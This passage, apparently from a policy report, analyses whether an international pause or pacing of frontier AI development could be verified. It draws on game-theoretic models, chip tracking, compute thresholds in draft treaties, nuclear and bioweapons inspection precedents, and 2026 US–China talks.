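Gan also counts the leader as defeated once the follower passes it. Yet in the same model, a leader that waited out the whole pause while the follower raced would still finish first after restarting, in month 39.6. The baseline date therefore applies only if the follower can do something decisive with a temporary lead. If all that matters is who finishes first, the follower has much less to gain by cheating.

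With inspections that only just pass this test, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. By Gan's formula, cutting this to 10 percent at the start of the pause would take six times as much monitoring, at a cost of 5.2, while cooperation gains each country only 1.5. The minimal inspections protect a country whose rival weighs gains and losses as the model assumes, but they offer little protection against a reckless rival.

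Finally, the leader must be willing to restart when it catches the follower cheating. It is willing in the baseline example, because an open race is worth 1.0 and continuing to wait is worth only 0.6. Those values assume that an open race carries a 40 percent chance of catastrophe. When Gan uses the full model's estimate of 80 percent, the leader would rather stay paused than race. The follower knows this, so at first no amount of monitoring can deter it from cheating. Safety research lowers the danger during the pause, and the threat to restart becomes credible after 6.1 months. The agreement can then hold until month 10.4.

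A very dangerous race thus gives both countries a strong reason to want a pause, but it weakens the leader's threat to restart development, which enforces the pause. If full-speed development carries only a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, the leader would readily restart, but the pause is worth so little that the countries stop paying for monitoring almost immediately.

### Inspections that expose too much

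Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that money is usually a minor obstacle and that countries refuse inspections mainly because of what else inspectors might see.

They model a state that might build a new weapon and another that wants to stop it. The second state can offer concessions in return for restraint, and it withdraws them if it catches the first one cheating. Let λ be the chance that a secret attempt succeeds in a given period, and τ the chance that inspectors spot an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded. Once the weapon exists, everybody knows about it. The cheat therefore loses its reward with a probability of λ + τ(1 − λ). Ignoring the small effect of discounting, it complies if

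[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × reward ≥ λ × (value of the weapon) − cost of the attempt.

Suppose the weapon is worth 60 to the state, an attempt costs 1, and the reward for complying is 20. If an attempt has a 10 percent chance of success, its expected gain after costs is 5, so deterring it requires at least a 25 percent chance that the state loses its reward. Because a successful attempt also forfeits the reward, inspectors need to spot only 17 percent of attempts. If the chance of success is 30 percent, the expected gain is 17 and inspectors must spot 79 percent. Others therefore have to watch a state more closely if it could build the weapon faster.

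Now suppose that inspections good enough to catch more than half of all attempts to cheat would also reveal where the inspected state's forces are and how to destroy them. The other state might then do better by attacking than by keeping the agreement. In the first case, inspections that catch between 17 and 50 percent of attempts would deter cheating without exposing the inspected state to attack. In the second case, no level of inspection would, because any inspections good enough to deter cheating would also expose it to attack.

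Iraq faced this problem after the 1991 Gulf War. It had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed the most intrusive inspections. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein's government feared that the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow it. The obstruction left other governments unsure whether the programmes had ended, which contributed to the 2003 American invasion. Coe and Vaynman find the same problem in the arms races between the world wars and in the Cold War. Together, the three cases account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries.

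Coe and Vaynman find that if inspectors could see whether a state was cheating and nothing else, some agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect monitoring, a state that cheated would face the same response as it would without an agreement, so neither side would risk anything by signing, and both would avoid the losses from competing. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, by contrast, perfect monitoring doesn't stop firms that still profit from racing. The results differ because Coe and Vaynman assume that competition reduces the two sides' combined payoff, and that states can pay each other to hold back, which Fudenberg and Koh's firms can't do.

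The dilemma is worst when what inspectors need to check is close to other secrets or looks much like something harmless. For this reason, Coe and Vaynman expect warships to be easier to limit than cyberweapons. AI has both problems, because a single data centre may do commercial, scientific and military work on similar chips, and a model's abilities are hard to judge from outside. Hendrycks and colleagues propose making data centres more transparent, but this would raise the same dilemma, because a government that fears sabotage may not want to show its rival which buildings matter most.

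### Paying a rival in knowledge

The leader in a race could offer to share knowledge with its rival if the rival agrees to hold back. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary paper, studies such a bargain between two states. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear power and checks that they aren't building bombs.

In the model, each state can pay for research, which sometimes produces a useful discovery and sometimes an accident that harms both. One future discovery will be transformative, but neither state knows which, and the race ends when a state makes it. Under the bargain, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard starts research, both return to racing.

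The leader is guaranteed to win. The laggard gives up its chance of winning but gets tested technology without paying for research. Both suffer fewer accidents because only one of them is experimenting.

Whether both states accept the bargain depends on how far ahead the leader is. In one example, both accept only when the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. When it is one ahead, the laggard would rather try to overtake it. When it is three or more ahead, the leader has so little to fear that it would rather keep its discoveries to itself. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. In the same example, they then reduce the harm from losing the race, which is the same for both states, from 4 to 1 per period. The laggard would now accept the bargain at any gap, but the leader would always refuse because it has too little to fear from a race.

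In other cases a wide gap is enough to prevent a race. If ordinary discoveries bring only small benefits, a laggard that is far behind may give up research even without a bargain. If accidents are harmful enough, the leader may keep sharing with a distant laggard just to prevent it from experimenting. But if ordinary discoveries are too valuable compared with the harm from accidents, the two states race however wide the gap is.

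Sharing knowledge with the laggard may work better than paying it to stay out, because shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to enforce the deal by threatening to race. If the leader only paid, the gap would grow until the laggard could no longer make that threat, and the leader would have no reason to go on paying. The laggard would foresee this and start racing earlier, so the deal could fail from the start.

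The bargain can sometimes survive with very little verification. Stafford and Trager consider a laggard that can do research in secret, although an accident would reveal it. For some parameter values, the laggard still prefers not to do the research, because it would have to pay for it and risk accidents while the leader was already supplying it with discoveries. In a second case, the leader can hide its discoveries, and the two states can agree on a fixed schedule in which the leader hands over one discovery every few periods. This arrangement may break down through bad luck, since the laggard can't tell a leader that has found nothing new from one that is holding back.

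The bargain takes the laggard out of the race but doesn't slow the leader's work on the transformative technology, so the laggard has to accept that it will lose. A government that expected defeat to leave it at its rival's mercy would probably want more than a supply of older discoveries, since the leader would have no reason to keep sharing them once it had won.

Sharing knowledge also has a drawback that this model leaves out. In Gan's model, halving the rate at which the leader's methods reach the follower gives a paused leader almost three more months before the follower catches up. A leader that shared its methods freely would have less time to respond to a breakout, and would need better inspections to be equally safe. It could reduce this problem by sharing useful things that do little to help a rival catch up, such as medical applications or older models, but the follower might then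 find the offer less attractive.

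## Could limits on AI development be verified now?

Governments could probably verify a limit on the largest AI training runs today if they let foreign inspectors into their data centres and switched off any chips whose work the inspectors couldn't check. For now, this would be expensive and would expose trade secrets. Verifying a ban on research into better algorithms, the methods that turn computing power and data into a capable model, would be much harder.

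Most proposals start with computing power because it comes from chips, which are physical objects that only a few companies can make.

### Finding the chips

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the work into tracking newly made chips, finding existing ones, and making sure that known chips do only what an agreement allows. (A GPU is the type of chip that does most AI work.)

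They think governments could track new chips now. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at these companies could register each chip and track it to a data centre. If that failed, governments could halt production at a few factories.

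No international register of AI chips exists yet. The nearest public substitute is a count by the research organisation Epoch AI, which has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that more work would identify most of the other owners but leave about a million chips unaccounted for, enough to fill a hundred data centres with 10,000 chips each. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't show where it is. Epoch AI has matched only 15 percent of the chips to specific buildings, although it looked only for large sites.

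Satellites can find large data centres without the owner's help. A data centre with the computing power of 10,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that is visible from space. A program that searches satellite images recognised every data centre above that size in its test sample and missed all four smaller ones. The 10,000-chip figure comes from this one analysis and assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. Intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites. If a government were trying to hide a data centre, Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out a secret one with between 10,000 and 100,000 chips, though they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

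Data centres get much harder to find as they get smaller. By one estimate, the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, but between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

### Checking what the chips are doing

Once inspectors have found a chip, they need to know whether it is answering customers' questions or training a more powerful model. In August 2026 IFP, a Washington think tank, described four methods that could tell them without revealing much else:

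- Meters in a data centre would record a few measurements, such as power use, that suggest what kind of work is going on.
- Secure components inside the chips would confirm how the owner was using them. Nvidia already sells a less robust version of this technology.
- Spot checks would rerun a small sample of the data centre's work to see whether it matched what the owner had declared.
- A trusted AI system would examine secret files, report only whether the owner had kept the agreement, and then wipe its memory.

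Inspectors might deter cheating with spot checks, without seeing everything. Suppose they rerun a random 1 percent of all jobs, and every rerun of a forbidden job exposes it. They would then have a 45 percent chance of catching a breach that took 60 jobs, which in the previous section's example is just enough to deter a developer that put its own risk of disaster at 15 percent. If the breach took 220 jobs, the chance would be 89 percent, just enough to deter a developer that put its risk at zero. They would have only a 10 percent chance of catching a breach that took ten jobs, so this method suits long training runs better than brief experiments.

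IFP considers none of the four methods mature. Even by optimistic counts, barely 50 people worldwide work on verifying AI agreements, and most of the promising ideas don't have working prototypes yet. Testing them is expensive, because one advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and an ideal test cluster might cost tens of millions. IFP wants American companies and the government to build such clusters together, then hold contests in which teams sign mock agreements and win prizes for cheating undetected or for catching another team cheating.

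Without these tools, inspectors would need cameras, constant access to the chips, and the power to shut down a site when they couldn't tell what it was doing. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to work at any site the inspectors know about, since the operator can cut the power to every chip from one place. IFP warns that an agreement to pace AI might then amount to a pause. Inspectors with so much access could also learn a company's methods or see its customers' data, the exposure problem Coe and Vaynman described.

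### Checking research

A limit on computing power gets weaker as algorithms improve. Suppose better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given ability to a third each year. An ability that takes 100 units today would take about one unit four years from now, and a limit of 50 units would no longer prevent it. A lasting agreement might therefore have to restrict research as well.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 measures that could help verify limits on AI research. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence. The main difficulty is that research can require very few chips. About half the new methods behind two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips to develop. Scher knows of no way to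 find every group of chips that size.

Ideas that work in small experiments often fail in large ones, so researchers need more chips to find out which are worth using. At registered data centres, inspectors could review the code for large training runs and look for important methods that were unknown before the agreement. This could keep the results of secret research out of the largest data centres, though it would not catch all of the research itself.

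Inspectors could also watch the researchers. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of people, or perhaps only thousands, could advance the most capable AI. Governments could start using whistleblowers, interviews and ordinary intelligence work now. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement could offer similar rewards, along with asylum for whistleblowers and their families. It could also place inspectors in laboratories full time, as regulators have done at every US nuclear power plant since 1978.

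Scher guesses that a ban would reduce work on frontier AI research to between 1 and 10 percent of its previous level, because most people and companies obey the law. This guess depends on people believing that governments would enforce the ban. The remaining work could matter more as AI systems take over research. A secret project would then need chips but few people, and so would have few potential whistleblowers.

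The table compares the main checks. The delays are rough judgements, because nobody has tried these checks under a real AI agreement.

| Check | What it could establish | Likely delay | Available now? | What else it could expose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Who has new chips, and where | Days to weeks | Feasible, but not in place | Sales and stocks |
| Satellite images | Where large data centres are | Weeks to months | Yes | Possible military targets |
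| Resident inspectors | Whether a known site is breaking the rules | Days | Yes, if governments allow it | Models, methods and customers' data |
| Meters and on-chip checks | What kind of work known chips are doing | Hours to days | No | Little, if they work as planned |
| Intelligence and whistleblowers | Whether a secret project exists | Unpredictable, perhaps years | Yes | Varies with the source |
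| Code reviews and staff monitoring | Whether a known laboratory is doing banned research | Days to months | Partly | Research plans and private lives |

Scher warns that a government could misuse some of these measures for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Staff monitoring carries more of this risk than whistleblower protection, which intrudes very little.

### Nuclear inspections

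Nuclear agreements work best when inspectors have something to count. New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers each. The two countries exchanged data twice a year, and each could inspect the other up to 18 times a year to check its figures. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Good counting methods could not keep the agreement going once relations between the two governments collapsed.

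The International Atomic Energy Agency counts nuclear material. It treats 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, as roughly enough for a bomb. If that much unused material goes missing in a form suitable for weapons, it aims to detect the loss within a month. Inspectors make about 3,000 visits a year to some 1,300 sites, at a cost of roughly €150 million.

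Iraq ran a secret uranium enrichment programme in the 1980s while inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency were visiting its declared sites. After this came to light in 1991, the agency drew up stronger rules that let inspectors visit more places and test the environment for traces of nuclear work. Inspectors of AI chips would face the same problem, because checks at known data centres reveal little about unknown ones.

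Computing power resembles nuclear material because it is physical, comes from a few suppliers, and is hard to hide in large amounts. But the agency can tell weapons-grade uranium from reactor fuel by measuring it, while the same AI chip can run a permitted chatbot and train a forbidden model on the same day. The agency has also used the same 8-kilogram figure for decades, whereas AI inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller groups of chips as algorithms improved.

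### The treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention has almost 190 members but no inspectors. Its permanent support office has had three or four staff, while the International Atomic Energy Agency employs about 2,500 people. Members spent more than six years negotiating an inspection system before the United States rejected the draft in 2001. American officials argued that inspections would not catch cheats and would put commercial and biodefence secrets at risk.

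The Soviet Union ran its vast secret programme despite having signed this treaty. Western governments learned the programme's true scale only in 1989, 17 years after the signing, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain. By comparison, a leader in Gan's model of an AI pause had at most 12 months to discover a breakout and respond.

For verification, research on algorithms is more like biology than nuclear material. A small team can do it with ordinary equipment, much of the work has harmless uses, and a researcher can take a discovery elsewhere just by remembering it. Algorithms are easier to control than biology in one respect, because developers need many chips to get the most from a new method. Checks on computing power therefore also limit what a secret research team can achieve.

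A right to inspect may also go unused. Scher notes that the Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" anywhere in another member's territory, which that member can't refuse. No member has ever used this right. If governments were equally reluctant to accuse each other over AI, challenge inspections would do little to make detecting violations more likely.

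### What companies and governments have agreed

No arrangement that companies or governments made in 2026 limits how fast anyone develops AI. Only draft treaties would do that, and no government has adopted one.

| Arrangement | Does it limit speed? | Who checks? | What would a breach cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pacing the Frontier letter | No | Nobody | Nothing, as it binds nobody |
| Outside-evaluator pledges | No | Evaluators inside the companies | Mainly reputation |
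| White House Accord | No | Company staff, outside auditors and board committees | Mainly reputation |
| US-China dialogue | No | Nobody so far | Nothing announced |
| Draft treaties | Yes | International inspectors | Largely undecided |

In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed the Pacing the Frontier letter, which asked the US government to support an international effort to "develop the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. IFP points out that the request could mean many different policies. It suggests setting danger thresholds for AI that does AI research. A company that crossed a threshold would have a reason to move chips and staff to safety work or to new uses for existing AI.

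In September Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others, and Altman said OpenAI would match it. Such evaluators could shorten the detection lag, as Fudenberg and Koh suggested, but only if they could tell rivals what they found.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September applies to more companies but has the same weakness. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI promised to monitor their models, set up internal teams to test the controls, hire independent auditors or evaluators, and have a board committee oversee the results. The Accord doesn't appoint a government auditor or require a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Instead, the companies will meet to develop common standards. Gan notes that they don't have to publish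 the audits, so a company can't use them to check on its competitors. The Accord is voluntary and sets no penalties, although its text suggests that lawmakers might later make its promises law.

A federal task force may propose something stronger. The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October, is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days (by about the start of February 2027), according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

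### Talks between America and China

The United States and China set up their AI dialogue in September to "exchange views on risks and benefits", according to both governments' statements, reproduced in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). They also agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. On 10 November Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

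The incident channel could stop one country from mistaking the other's runaway AI for a deliberate attack. But each country would have to report its own failures, and nobody would check whether it did.

After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has said how anyone would monitor this. The two governments also have to decide which operations count as major and how much a person must do. Even if both countries kept this agreement perfectly, they could still develop AI at full speed. The "joint guardrails" Trump promised might go further, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what they would cover or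 when negotiations would start.

Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent thinks China is ordering few of the Nvidia chips it is still allowed to buy because it wants to develop its own. He thinks China's chip industry is probably many years behind. If China catches up, inspectors will no longer be able to track most of the world's AI chips by monitoring TSMC and its suppliers, and a chip register will need China's cooperation.

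IFP proposes using the dialogue to prepare for verification and draw up joint guidelines on rapid AI progress. Trump and Xi planned to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### What the draft treaties would limit

Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposals that would ban training runs that use more than a fixed number of calculations. The strictest, a draft agreement from Scher and others at MIRI, sets the limit at 10^24. *Building the Pause Button*, by Al Ramiah and colleagues, sets it at 10^25. *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* both set it at 10^27.

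The choice of limit determines how small a site inspectors must be able to find. The next table shows how long 10,000 H100s, about the smallest group that satellites can reliably detect, would take to reach each limit. It assumes that each chip does 4 × 10^14 calculations a second, about 40 percent of its maximum.

| Proposal | Largest training run allowed | Time for 10,000 H100s to reach the limit |
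|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | 10^24 | 3 days |
| *Building the Pause Button* | 10^25 | 1 month |
| *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 | 8 years |

Inspectors could therefore rely heavily on satellites to enforce the highest limit, at least until better algorithms made smaller training runs dangerous. Under the lowest limit, algorithms could improve further before permitted runs became dangerous, but inspectors would have to find much smaller sites. The MIRI draft would therefore move chips into monitored data centres and require monitoring of any group more powerful than 16 H100s. It would also restrict research that could make AI more capable.

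The drafts are less clear about what happens after a breach. The MIRI draft requires each country to prevent banned research, and Scher thinks punishments for individuals could include prison. IFP believes the United States could enforce limits on its own companies today with ordinary legal threats, but that this might put those companies at a disadvantage against Chinese competitors. Koopmanschap and Barten don't consider how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, or how other countries should respond to a government that cheats.
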